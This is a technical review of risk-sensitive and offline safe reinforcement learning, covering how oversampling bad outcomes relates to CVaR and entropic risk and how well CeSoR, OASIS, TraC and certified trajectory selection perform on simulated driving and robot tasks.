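Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, sort transitions by which policy acted rather than by what happened next. A student policy practises changing lanes on a simulated highway. If it gets too close to another vehicle, a teacher policy trained on a simpler task takes over for the rest of the episode. Each policy's transitions go into a separate buffer. The teacher's share of each batch depends on how often it has intervened, and falls as the student improves.

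Who is driving depends on earlier events, not on the outcome of the current action. Sorting by driver therefore leaves the outcomes of each state-action pair in their true proportions, and changing the mix of drivers only reweights the pairs. Even this bias is small if the teacher's share of a batch equals its share of recent driving, because the samples then roughly match recent experience. Huang and colleagues present the teacher's falling share as an advantage, since it keeps the student from concentrating too much on risky situations and helps it drive well in ordinary ones. But as the student improves, dangerous situations also fade from the training data, which is how networks come to forget them. The fixed share in Ju and colleagues' batches avoids this but distorts the probabilities.

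In medium traffic, the trained student crashed in 1% of test episodes, compared with 5% for a learner with a similar safety constraint but no teacher. Parts of the system other than the two buffers could explain this difference. The student also receives a penalty for actions the teacher would be unlikely to take, learns under a safety constraint, and gives less weight to teacher transitions that fit its own policy poorly. Huang and colleagues tested versions without the adaptive intervention, the penalty or the weighting, but did not test one with a single buffer. The version without any of these three parts crashed in 34% to 39% of test episodes, depending on traffic. It appears to have kept both buffers, in which case separate sampling alone did little to make the driving safe.

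## Oversampling bad outcomes to optimise a stated measure of risk

A designer who fills 80% of each batch with failures usually picks that number because training works well with it. The learner then trades average reward against bad outcomes at a rate that nobody chose. The designer can instead choose a measure of risk first and derive the sampling probabilities from it.

### Conditional value at risk

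The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the mean, and as α goes to zero it approaches the worst outcome. Risky pays +10 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise. The worst half of its outcomes therefore contains all the accidents, which are 10% of the total, and enough ordinary outcomes to supply the other 40%. At α = 0.5 its CVaR is

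(0.1 × (−50) + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = −2

Safe always pays +2, so its CVaR is +2 at every level.

A second definition of CVaR, the dual form, links it to biased sampling. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) state both definitions in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. In the dual form, CVaR is the lowest mean obtainable by reweighting the outcomes, if no outcome's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.5 the factor is 2, so the share of accidents can rise from 10% to 20%, which lowers the mean to 10 − 60 × 0.2 = −2, the same value as before. A learner that samples outcomes with these probabilities and averages them gets exactly the CVaR.

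For any α of at least 0.1, accidents have a weight of 0.1/α, so Risky is worth 10 − 6/α. This equals Safe's +2 at α = 0.75. Accidents then have a weight of 2/15, which is also the share of replayed outcomes at which biased replay changes the choice. Making each accident twice as likely to be drawn as an ordinary outcome corresponds to α = 0.55.

Other sampling rules don't correspond to a single α. If accidents always make up half of an action's samples, α is twice the accident rate, so it is 0.2 for Risky but 0.002 for an action that goes wrong once in a thousand times. The same is true of the variance-weighted rule, because it largely ignores how often each reward occurred. With α fixed at 0.5, the one-in-a-thousand accident lowers that action's value only from 9.94 to 9.88, and the learner still prefers the action to Safe. The learner would prefer Safe only if α were below 7.5 times the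 accident rate, or 0.0075 here. The choice of α therefore determines how rare an accident must be before it no longer affects which action the learner prefers.

### Exponential tilting and entropic risk

Another way to favour bad outcomes is exponential tilting, which multiplies the true probability of each outcome x by exp(−βx) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The related measure is the entropic risk,

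−(1/β) ln( mean of exp(−βx) )

With this definition, a positive β means risk aversion (*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, 2026). The measure approaches the mean as β goes to zero and the worst outcome as β grows without limit (*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, 2025).

Its dual form follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives in full. The entropic risk is the lowest value, over all reweightings, of

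mean under the new probabilities + (1/β) × relative entropy

The relative entropy measures how far the new probabilities depart from the true ones, and equals the sum of q ln(q/p) over all outcomes, where p is an outcome's true probability and q its new one. The tilted probabilities minimise the average outcome plus the entropy term. But a learner that samples from them estimates only the average. Because the omitted entropy term is positive, the estimate lies below the entropic risk.

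| β | Accidents among tilted samples of Risky | Mean of tilted samples | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 13% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.008 | 15% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 27% | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.05 | 69% | −31.4 | −11.4 |

At β = 0.008, a designer who wants to maximise entropic risk should choose Risky, but the tilted samples make the learner choose Safe. For small β, tilted sampling is roughly twice as cautious as the measure it seems to implement, because the tilted mean is below the ordinary mean by about β times the variance, while the entropic risk is below it by about β/2 times the variance.

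For larger β, the tilted mean stops being a sensible objective. If Risky's ordinary reward rises from +10 to +20 with accidents unchanged, the entropic risk at β = 0.05 improves from −11.4 to −8.8, but the tilted mean falls from −31.4 to −35.0. The better reward makes ordinary outcomes rarer in the samples, and this outweighs the gain. Hau and colleagues require a risk measure to be monotone, meaning that improving an outcome can never lower the measure's value, so the tilted mean at a fixed β does not qualify.

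One repair is to draw outcomes in their true proportions, average exp(−βx), and take the logarithm at the end. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) studies the corresponding objective for losses. The other is to hold the relative entropy fixed across actions and let β vary. The tilted mean then equals a third measure, the entropic value at risk, which Hau and colleagues define at level α as the lowest mean among reweightings whose relative entropy is at most −ln α. For Risky at β = 0.05, the relative entropy is about 1.0, so the tilted mean of −31.4 is its entropic value at risk at α ≈ 0.37.

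*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes every convex risk measure as a worst-case mean with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. In CVaR, the penalty is zero if no probability is raised by more than a factor of 1/α and infinite otherwise, so the mean under worst-case sampling equals CVaR. Entropic risk penalises every departure, however small, so the sampled mean alone leaves out the penalty.

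### Risk in a sequence of decisions

In these examples the episode ends after one choice. In longer tasks, biased replay optimises a measure of risk only under two further conditions.

First, the weight of an outcome must depend on the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose a robot brakes on a slippery floor. Nine times in ten it stops, with a reward of −1 for wear, and nothing more happens. One time in ten the brakes fail to engage, which gives an immediate reward of 0 but leads to a state worth −50. At γ = 0.9, braking is worth −5.4 on average. If the designer doubles the weight of the outcome with the lower immediate reward, the learner trains on successful stops more often, and its estimate rises to about −3.3, making braking look safer.

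Weights based on the whole target avoid this mistake, but they change with the Q-values. With CVaR, the updates remain stable when the outcome probabilities are known. If every target changes by at most d, the CVaR also changes by at most d, so discounting still brings any two Q-tables closer together. The tilted mean can change by more than the targets do. For Risky at β = 0.05, small changes in the two targets can move it by up to 1.7 times as much, and a discount of 0.9 is not enough to offset that.

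The second condition concerns what the designer wants to measure. Applying CVaR at each step does not give the CVaR of the total return. Suppose the robot must take Risky twice, without discounting. The total is −100 with probability 0.01, −40 with probability 0.18 and +20 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the total is

(0.01 × (−100) + 0.09 × (−40)) / 0.1 = −46

CVaR at α = 0.1, applied at each step, gives −50 twice, which sums to −100. A learner that uses this stepwise measure would accept a certain loss of 60 to avoid the two gambles, but one that applies CVaR to the total would not.

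In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) explain the difference as a limit on how much the transition probabilities can be changed. They prove that the CVaR of the total is the worst mean that can result if the factors multiplying these probabilities have a product of at most 1/α along any trajectory. In the example, the limit is a factor of 10. Using all of it on the second choice makes an accident there certain, but leaves the first choice with its true mean of +4, for a total of −46. Stepwise CVaR allows the full factor of 10 at both choices. Chow and colleagues call this very conservative because the worst can happen at every step.

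The stepwise measure can also be more lenient than the CVaR of the total. Suppose a coin toss decides between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays +100 nine times in ten and −100 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total is −10. Calculated stepwise, the CVaR is 60 for the gamble and 0 for the alternative. The worst half of the coin toss is then the certain 0, so the overall value is 0 and the possible loss of 100 does not affect it.

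A designer may still prefer the stepwise measure, because a plan that is best at the start remains best later. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) develops this approach. Entropic risk largely avoids the conflict. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) reports that, apart from the mean, it is the only relevant measure based on the outcome distribution alone for which the stepwise calculation gives the risk of the total. It therefore has its own Bellman equations, the step-by-step relations that Q-learning solves (*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, 2025). With discounting, β has to shrink by the factor γ at each step, and a learner that keeps β constant optimises a different objective.

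For the CVaR of the total, the best action can depend on what has already happened. CVaR is also the highest value, over all targets t, of

t − (1/α) × average shortfall below t

so for a given target the learner should minimise the average shortfall. Suppose the target is 0 and one choice remains. With −2 so far, Safe reaches the target exactly, while Risky leaves an average shortfall of 5.2. With −100 so far, both actions leave the total below the target, and Risky has the smaller average shortfall, 96 against 98. The learner then behaves as if risk no longer mattered. A sampling rule that depends only on the current state and action cannot produce both choices.

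One remedy is to add the accumulated reward to the state. Chow and colleagues added the current risk level instead, but Hau and colleagues prove that this can produce a suboptimal policy, no matter how finely the levels are divided. The method evaluates a fixed policy correctly. But when used to find the best policy, it allows a different action for each possible reweighting of the outcomes, while a real policy must use the same actions for all of them. Methods that track accumulated reward do not have this flaw.

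### Training on the worst episodes

Policy-gradient methods can learn from complete episodes instead of single transitions, adjusting the policy's parameters to make the actions in better episodes more likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a version for CVaR, called GCVaR. It uses only the worst fraction α of the episodes in a batch and weights each by its return minus the α-quantile, the return that separates these episodes from the rest.

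An ordinary policy gradient averages over all episodes, so subtracting any constant from the returns does not change the result on average. Subtracting the quantile is essential when the gradient uses only the worst episodes. Without it, adding 100 points to every return would change the direction of learning, even though the best policy would stay the same. Tamar and colleagues show that omitting the subtraction can cause an arbitrarily large error. Their estimator becomes accurate as the batch grows, and they prove that learning converges to a local optimum if returns are continuous and sufficiently smooth. For small α, few episodes count, so they recommend drawing bad episodes more often and correcting for this with importance weights.

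Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that training on the worst episodes can fail for another reason, which they call "blindness to success". In their maze, reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route takes away an average of 32 points. The long route has a lower average return than the short one but a better CVaR at α = 0.05.

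GCVaR first learned to avoid the short route. At one stage up to half of its episodes took the long route, but these were never among the worst 5%, so they never influenced the policy. Most of the time, the worst episodes all ended with a return of −32, without reaching either the guard or the goal. Their returns then equalled the quantile, so every weight was zero and learning stopped.

Suppose a fraction b of a policy's returns is tied at the lowest value, with b greater than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

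n · exp( −2N (b − α)² )

where N is the number of episodes per step. For b = 0.25, α = 0.05, N = 400 and a million steps, this is below one in ten million. Tamar and colleagues' convergence proof does not contradict this result, because continuous returns exclude such ties.

### Hard conditions instead of bad episodes

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, separates low returns caused by bad luck, such as a guard on the short route, from those caused by bad decisions, such as wandering until time runs out. Ranking episodes only by return does not distinguish the two causes.

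CeSoR makes two changes. It starts with a risk level of 1, so that all episodes count, and lowers the level linearly to α over the first 80% of training. It also adds a sampler that searches for hard conditions, such as a high chance of a guard. After each batch, the sampler selects episodes with low returns and refits the distribution of conditions to them. A fifth of the episodes (half in one of the tasks) still come from the original distribution, which prevents the oversampling from distorting the quantile estimate and allows the sampler to detect if other conditions become dangerous.

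Each episode under the altered conditions gets an importance weight, which is the probability of its conditions under the original distribution divided by their probability under the altered one. If the sampler raised the chance of a guard from 20% to 90%, an episode with a guard would have a weight of 0.22 and one without a guard a weight of 8. With these weights, episodes with a guard would again account for 20% of the total. For numerical stability, Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5. This would reduce the weight of 8 to 5 and raise the share of episodes with a guard to 29%, so some of the bias would remain.

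Greenberg and colleagues write that the sampler preserves risk aversion while the risk level is still high. With exact weights it couldn't do this on average, because the weights would cancel the change in conditions. The effect must therefore come from the limit on the weights, from less noisy estimates, or from both.

| Method, in the maze | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
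| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| GCVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

In the maze, CeSoR learned the long route. With the gradual risk level but no sampler, the learner took the short route, and with the sampler alone it failed to learn from successful episodes, as GCVaR had. A method that learns the whole distribution of returns and trains for CVaR also ended at −32 on both measures.

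In the second task, a car had to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds without a collision. The leading car braked hard with a probability of 0.2% at each of its 20 decisions. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods. It kept a larger distance and avoided the rare accidents that the ordinary learner had. GCVaR had a worse CVaR than the ordinary learner, which was not trained to reduce risk.

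The third task was to rent servers for a website whose traffic suddenly doubled once every three days on average. CeSoR's CVaR cost at α = 0.01 was 44% lower than the ordinary learner's and 17% lower than GCVaR's. Its average cost was 7% higher than the ordinary learner's and 33% lower than GCVaR's. GCVaR kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR normally used five and added more during peaks.

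Greenberg and colleagues show how returns vary between test episodes, but we can infer little from this about how much they would vary between training runs. Their convergence proof also assumes continuous returns, so it does not cover the tied returns that motivated the method.

CeSoR runs new episodes under chosen conditions instead of drawing on a replay buffer. This requires a simulator or some control over the real environment, such as choosing the hours at which a car collects data. CeSoR can therefore sample a dangerous condition before one has occurred by chance, which biased replay cannot do. But oversampling accidents this way makes new ones happen, which causes harm outside a simulator.

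### Q-learning for the CVaR of the total return

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) optimises the CVaR of the total discounted return without biased sampling. The method adds to the state a number z that starts at minus the target and grows with each reward, so a negative z means the learner is still short of its target. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this kind of state in 2011, and it is still used, for example in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026).

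In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the learner gets no signal until the end of the episode. Their updates also lead to the right values only within a narrow class of functions. Among bounded functions, the only fixed point is zero everywhere, which carries no information. Muni and colleagues replace the missing signal with the amount by which each step reduces the shortfall,

max(−z, 0) − max(−(r + z), 0)

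and then divide the new z by γ to account for discounting.

With a target of 2, Safe removes the whole shortfall and earns 2. Risky removes it nine times in ten but otherwise adds 50 to it, for an average of −3.2, so Safe is better. With a target of 10, Risky is better, earning 4 on average to Safe's 2. A final search over targets converts these values into CVaRs. At α = 0.5, the target of 2 gives a CVaR of 2 and the target of 10 gives −2, so the learner starts with a target of 2 and chooses Safe. Because the table covers all targets, one training run produces policies for every α.

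Muni and colleagues prove that their update brings any two bounded tables closer by the factor γ, and that its only fixed point gives the optimal CVaR. Since z is continuous, they round it to a grid with spacing Δ. If the environment is known and no reward is positive (one can subtract a constant to ensure this), rounding down gives a policy whose CVaR is at most

γΔ / ( (1 − γ) α )

below the best possible. At γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and a spacing of 0.01, this is 1.8 points. Rarer accidents call for a smaller α, and therefore for a finer grid.

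Their Q-learning version converges with probability 1 to the optimal values on the grid, under the usual step-size conditions. Each real transition updates the entries for every z, because the effect of a reward on z is known. The learner still has to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the proof guarantees no more safety during training than the proof for biased replay does.

In the test, a simulated robot lost 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slipped in an unintended direction. Over ten runs, the learned policies entered fewer craters as α fell, and at low α their CVaR was better than that of a policy trained to optimise the mean. The learned policies closely matched those computed from the known environment, except around α = 0.5 to 0.6, where the best route changes. Later penalties are discounted, so a crater late in the episode counts for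 less than an early one. All of these experiments used tables rather than neural networks, which Muni and colleagues leave to future work.

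## Reweighting recorded data for safety: single transitions and whole trajectories

Most of the methods so far let the learner gather new experience, which can cause real accidents. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training only on existing data, such as driving logs. The learner then can't try an action to check its value, so it may overestimate actions that rarely occur in the data. Most offline methods therefore keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. The simplest, behaviour cloning, only imitates that behaviour.

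### What reweighting does to an imitator

In a table, a clone chooses each action as often as the action appears in its training samples for that state. If μ(a | s) is the recorded share of action a in state s, and w(s, a) is the weight of its transitions, the clone's policy is

π(a | s) = μ(a | s) w(s, a) / Σ μ(a′ | s) w(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′. Pair reweighting, which leaves the fixed point of tabular Q-learning where it was, therefore changes a clone directly. Suppose the data for the Risky/Safe example hold 1,000 transitions for each action, with 100 accidents among the Risky ones. A clone then picks Risky half the time. If each Risky transition is three times as likely to be drawn, it picks Risky 75% of the time.

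Oversampling accidents can make an imitator less safe, even when it makes a Q-learner safer. Doubling the weight of each accident makes a Q-learner switch from Risky to Safe. But it also raises the share of Risky transitions in the samples, so an imitator picks Risky 52% of the time instead of 50%. To make the imitator safer, the designer has to sample accidents less often.

Many offline learners combine the two approaches, maximising value while paying a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. With a common form of the penalty, the resulting policy is proportional to

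μ(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / η )

where a larger η means closer imitation. At η = 2, doubling the weight of accidents lowers the share of Risky choices from 73% to 20%, if both μ and Q come from the reweighted samples. At η = 100, it raises the share from 50.5% to 51.7%. The two effects cancel at η ≈ 51.5, so the same sampling rule can make one offline learner safer and another more dangerous.

### Reweighting trajectories and generating missing ones

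A designer can also give one weight to a whole trajectory, the complete record of an episode. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *OASIS* on tasks where each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the average total cost must stay below a limit. They call a dataset "tempting" if it comes from policies that earn more reward than the best policy within the limit. Such policies must exceed the limit, so a learner that stays close to them will tend to exceed it too. A "conservative" dataset comes from policies with low costs but also low rewards.

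In the test, the weight of a trajectory with total reward R and total cost C was proportional to

exp( α₁R² + α₂(C − κ)² )

where κ is the cost limit and both coefficients were 1. As printed, the formula gives more weight to trajectories the further their cost is from the limit, in either direction. With costs measured in multiples of the limit, a trajectory at three times the limit would have about 55 times the weight of one exactly at the limit with the same reward. The second term may be missing a minus sign.

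Reweighting worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour, but failed on a tempting dataset, which lacked the trajectories the learner needed. Reweighting cannot create a safe and rewarding trajectory if none was recorded. If only a few were recorded, the learner has to rely heavily on them. For example, if ten of 1,000 trajectories are safe, each safe one needs 99 times the weight of an unsafe one for the safe trajectories to make up half of the samples, and that half then repeats the same ten episodes.

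Yao and colleagues therefore generate new data. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step, on short stretches of recorded trajectories labelled with their total reward and cost. Given a recorded state and a requested reward and cost, the model generates the states that follow. A second model infers the action that leads from each state to the next, and further models estimate the rewards and costs. The generator can join parts of different trajectories into a new sequence. But the safety of the new data depends on these models, because the estimated costs are not checked against real episodes.

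Yao and colleagues then use the generated data to train BCQ-Lag, a Q-learner that stays near recorded actions and has an adjustable penalty on cost. They tested it on tempting datasets for six simulated tasks, in which a ball, car or drone has to run or circle within boundaries. BCQ-Lag's average costs were about two to five times the limit when it was trained on the original data, but it stayed within the limit on all six tasks when trained on the generated data.

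These averages cover three training runs per task, and the runs differed widely. The average cost was 0.79 times the limit for the running drone, with a standard deviation of 0.54, and 0.89 times the limit for the circling car, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so at least one of the three runs must have exceeded the limit on both tasks. The circling car kept almost all of its reward, but the running drone's reward fell from 0.76 to 0.13 of the highest in the dataset.

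A theorem bounds how far the policy's expected discounted cost can exceed the limit. The bound is 2C/(1 − γ) times the combined errors of the generator, the action model and the learner's imitation, where C is the highest cost of a single step. At γ = 0.99 and C = 1, this factor is 200, so a combined error of 0.1 would let the cost exceed the limit by as much as 20. The theorem assumes that, for some requested reward and cost, the generator comes close to the states the best safe policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so a designer can't check this assumption.

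### Learning from undesirable trajectories

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) also judge whole trajectories in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, but use the bad ones as examples of what to avoid. Their method, TraC, puts the safe trajectories with the highest rewards into a desirable set. The undesirable set contains all unsafe trajectories and the safe ones with the lowest rewards. Every unsafe trajectory has a weight of 1, however far it exceeded the limit. The safe trajectories in the two sets have weights between 0.5 and 1, depending on their rewards.

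TraC starts with a clone of the whole dataset and compares the new policy with it. The score of a trajectory is

Σ γᵗ α log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) )

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the clone and α sets the scale. The score is positive if the new policy makes the recorded actions more likely overall. A sigmoid function converts it into the probability that the trajectory is desirable, and training adjusts the policy until these probabilities match the labels. For example, if the policy makes each of ten actions 10% more likely than the clone does, and α and γ are 1, the score is 0.95 and the probability 0.72.

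It would be simpler to clone the desirable trajectories and subtract the same objective for the undesirable ones, but that can be unstable. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the learner could keep improving its objective by making a bad action ever less likely. With the sigmoid, the improvement levels off once the trajectory is unlikely enough. Gong and colleagues report that TraC earned high rewards within the cost limit on most of 38 simulated tasks and outperformed earlier methods.

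Sorting by results can still go wrong when outcomes depend on luck. In the Risky/Safe data, 1,900 trajectories have no accident. If the top quarter of these goes into the desirable set and the bottom quarter into the undesirable set, the desirable set contains 475 Risky choices that happened to end well, and the undesirable set contains 475 Safe choices and the 100 accidents. If both sets have equal influence, TraC would make Risky more likely, because lucky gambles count as good behaviour. Luck probably matters less in long episodes, where costs build up over many steps.

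### Reweighting single transitions with exact safety values

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) compares reweighting single transitions with selecting whole trajectories. Haroon and Fleming used recorded data for 15 simulated tasks and counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was within the budget. In five tasks, robots walk, run or swim under a speed limit, with a budget of 20. In the other ten, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25.

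To reweight transitions, they gave every state a safety value and computed each transition's advantage A, which measures how much the transition improves that value. In cloning, they weighted each transition by exp(A/β), capped at 20. A smaller β makes the weights more unequal. On nine of the tasks, they compared learned values with exact ones from the benchmark's cost function. The table gives average costs for four of these tasks.

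| Safety values | HalfCheetah (budget 20) | Ant (20) | PointGoal1 (25) | PointGoal2 (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, cloning all data | 106 | 175 | 37 | 77 |
| Learned, states only | 0 | 0 | 22 | 50 |
| Exact cost of each step, states only | 235 | 169 | 35 | 84 |
| Exact future cost, states only | 297 | 251 | 33 | 74 |
| Trained on exact future cost, states and actions | 0 | 5 | 32 | 50 |

With the exact cost of each step, the simulated running robot HalfCheetah reached a cost of 235 and the four-legged Ant reached 169. Neither result is clearly better than cloning all the data, though the HalfCheetah figure has a wide 95% interval of ±192 over three runs. Haroon and Fleming explain that the exact cost is zero until a violation occurs, whereas the learned value starts to fall beforehand, giving an early warning.

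On the same two robots, reweighting transitions stayed within budget with the learned values, and also with values trained on exact costs that take the action into account, so the two high figures alone don't show that the method must fail. Across the nine tasks, reweighting with the learned values met the budget on seven, and the final trajectory method met it on eight. The difference in reward was larger. On HalfCheetah, the reweighted policy's reward was 544 and the trajectory method's was 2,124.

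The evidence is stronger on two of the navigation tasks. Across all the values, weighting formulas and settings of β in Haroon and Fleming's tables, the lowest cost from reweighting transitions was about 27 on CarGoal2 and 42 on PointGoal2, both above the budget of 25. Trajectory selection reached about 19 and 21. In another test, they started with a policy cloned only from safe trajectories and then reweighted single transitions. Reweighting raised the policy's cost above the budget on five of the seven tasks where it had previously met it.

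### A case where the failure is unavoidable

Haroon and Fleming's explanation is that safety depends on behaviour over many steps, such as steering around a hazard, and that reweighting single transitions breaks this behaviour up. They prove this for a simple corridor in Proposition 4. At each of T steps, the learner chooses between a safe action with a cost of 0 and a risky action with a cost of 1. The total cost budget is zero. The state records only the step number, so both actions lead to the same next state.

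A fraction q of the recorded trajectories comes from an expert who always chooses the safe action. The rest come from a careless policy that chooses it with probability p, independently at each step. The share of safe actions at every step is then

p̄ = q + (1 − q)p

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.7, this is 0.76. About 22% of the ten-step trajectories contain no risky action, but a clone of all the data avoids risky actions for ten steps with probability only 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. In the data, a safe action is more likely after another safe action, because the expert may be in control. The clone cannot reproduce this pattern, since its only input is the step number and it samples each action independently.

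Suppose now that each safe transition has W times the weight of a risky one. By the formula for a weighted clone, the probability of a safe action becomes

p̄W / (p̄W + 1 − p̄)

If the weights come from the values of states, W is 1 because both actions lead to the same state, so even exact values change nothing. Weights that depend on the action do help, but the ratio needed grows in proportion to the length of the corridor.

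| Steps | No risky action, W = 1 | No risky action, W = 20 | W needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 85% | 30 |
| 100 | almost 0% | 21% | 300 |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 3,000 |

Selecting whole trajectories avoids the problem. Keeping only those with zero cost removes every risky action from the data, so the clone is perfectly safe for trajectories of any length. This requires only one zero-cost trajectory in the data, and with q = 0.2, the chance that 100 recorded trajectories include none from the expert is about two in ten billion.

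The zero budget makes this a severe test. With W = 20, the clone takes about 16 risky actions on average in 1,000 steps, compared with 240 for an unweighted clone. This would meet the budget of 20 in the robot tasks, which limits only average cost. The proof therefore shows that no fixed weight ratio can prevent all violations in ever longer corridors, but not that reweighting must exceed an ordinary cost budget, except when the weights can't distinguish the two actions.

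Real states also contain more information than a step number. A robot's position and speed partly reflect its earlier actions, so a clone can sometimes tell which kind of behaviour it is continuing. This may explain why PointGoal1 was the exception in the experiments. Haroon and Fleming had predicted in writing that no setting of β or the weight cap would meet the budget on three navigation tasks. They were wrong about PointGoal1, where lowering β from 3 to 0.1 reduced the cost from 30.5 to 16.4, within the budget of 25, while the reward fell from 17.5 to 10.8. Trajectory selection was safer still, with a cost of 8.8, but its reward was only 7.5.

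### Segments and whole trajectories

A segment, such as 30 consecutive steps, is longer than a single transition but shorter than a whole trajectory. Earlier researchers had proposed cloning only the safe segments of a dataset. Haroon and Fleming compared this with cloning only the safe trajectories, using the benchmark's exact costs to determine what was safe in both cases. Cloning safe segments met the budget on two of the 15 tasks, while cloning safe trajectories met it on 12.

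On CarGoal1, the segment version had an average cost of 31, compared with 22 for cloning everything and 9 for the trajectory version. Haroon and Fleming again attribute the segment version's result to the break-up of avoidance behaviour. Another likely reason is that a segment can end just before a violation. If the car drives fast towards a hazard for 30 steps and collides at step 31, a segment that ends at step 30 has zero cost, so the clone learns the approach as safe behaviour.

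Their own method also selects whole trajectories, but needs much less information about costs. It learns from 1,000 comparisons, each stating which of two 30-step segments is safer. A network assigns a value V to each state, and the probability that it gives to the first segment being safer is

1 / ( 1 + exp( −(V₁ − V₂) ) )

where V₁ and V₂ are the sums of the values in the two segments. If the sums differ by 2, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the comparisons.

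The comparisons depend only on sums of state values, so they don't determine the value of any single state. If two states always appear together, the network can raise one value and lower the other by the same amount without changing any prediction. The method therefore scores each trajectory by the average value of its states, which cancels much of this error, and clones the trajectories with the highest scores.

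With a threshold chosen from 200 labelled trajectories, this procedure met the budget on 12 of 15 tasks. Random selections of similar size met it on one task, and selections of the highest-reward trajectories met it on none. A classifier trained on 200 labels, with no comparisons, met the budget on 11 tasks, so the comparisons were less important than the earlier results suggest. The benchmark's cost function, rather than people, supplied all the comparisons and labels.

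### A certificate for the training set

The designer can also use the 200 labels to certify the selection. Each label shows only whether a trajectory exceeded its budget. The designer chooses the largest acceptable share of unsafe trajectories, α, and the acceptable probability of a wrong certificate, δ. Haroon and Fleming used α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1.

The designer must fix the scores and a list of thresholds before drawing the 200 trajectories at random. The first threshold keeps the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores, the next keeps 20%, and so on up to 70%. For each threshold, the test calculates how likely it would be to find so few unsafe labels if the selection contained too many unsafe trajectories.

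Suppose a threshold selects N trajectories, of which m are labelled and k of those are unsafe. The smallest number of unsafe trajectories that breaks the limit is K, the first whole number above αN. If the selection contained exactly K, the probability of finding k or fewer among the m labelled ones would be

p = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, m − i) / C(N, m), for i from 0 to k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. If the selection contained more than K unsafe trajectories, so low a count would be even less likely. A threshold passes if p is at most δ.

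For example, a threshold selects 1,000 trajectories, of which 60 are labelled and 7 of those are unsafe. The limit is 250 unsafe trajectories, so K is 251. If the selection contained 251 unsafe trajectories, about 15 of the 60 labels would be expected to be unsafe. The probability of 7 or fewer would be about 0.007, so the threshold passes. It would also pass with 10 unsafe labels (p ≈ 0.077), but not with 11 (p ≈ 0.136). The unsafe share of the sample therefore has to be well below the 25% limit. A selection in which 17% of trajectories are unsafe is well within the limit but would pass only a little more than half the time.

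The procedure tests the thresholds in order, from most to least selective. It stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed. If the first threshold fails, the procedure falls back on a cautious selection, which it reports as uncertified.

The whole sequence of up to 12 tests has the same error limit, δ, as a single test. The procedure stops at any failure, so it can return a selection with too many unsafe trajectories only if it passes the first threshold on the list that produces such a selection. The probability of that is at most δ. This limit holds however poor the scores are, though poor scores make certificates rarer.

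Because the order is fixed, the first test alone also decides whether the procedure issues any certificate. This test covers 15% of the trajectories, so only about 30 of the 200 labels count, and the test fails if more than about four of those are unsafe. On PointGoal1, the procedure issues a certificate for about 65% of random label samples, and 360 labels would raise this to 90%. If every selection on the list contains more than 25% unsafe trajectories, more labels won't help, because any certificate would be wrong and the probability of issuing one stays at or below δ.

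With the 200 labels, Haroon and Fleming obtained certificates on four of the 15 tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1.

### What the certificate guarantees

The guarantee is that, over random draws of the labelled sample,

P( a certificate is issued and more than 25% of the selection is unsafe ) ≤ 0.1

This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee that at most 10% of certificates are wrong. The total also includes draws that end in refusal, so if certificates are rare, most of them can be wrong without violating the guarantee. Haroon and Fleming measured this by repeating the draw 2,000 times for each of three sets of scores.

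| Task | Draws with a certificate | Draws with a wrong certificate | Share of certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

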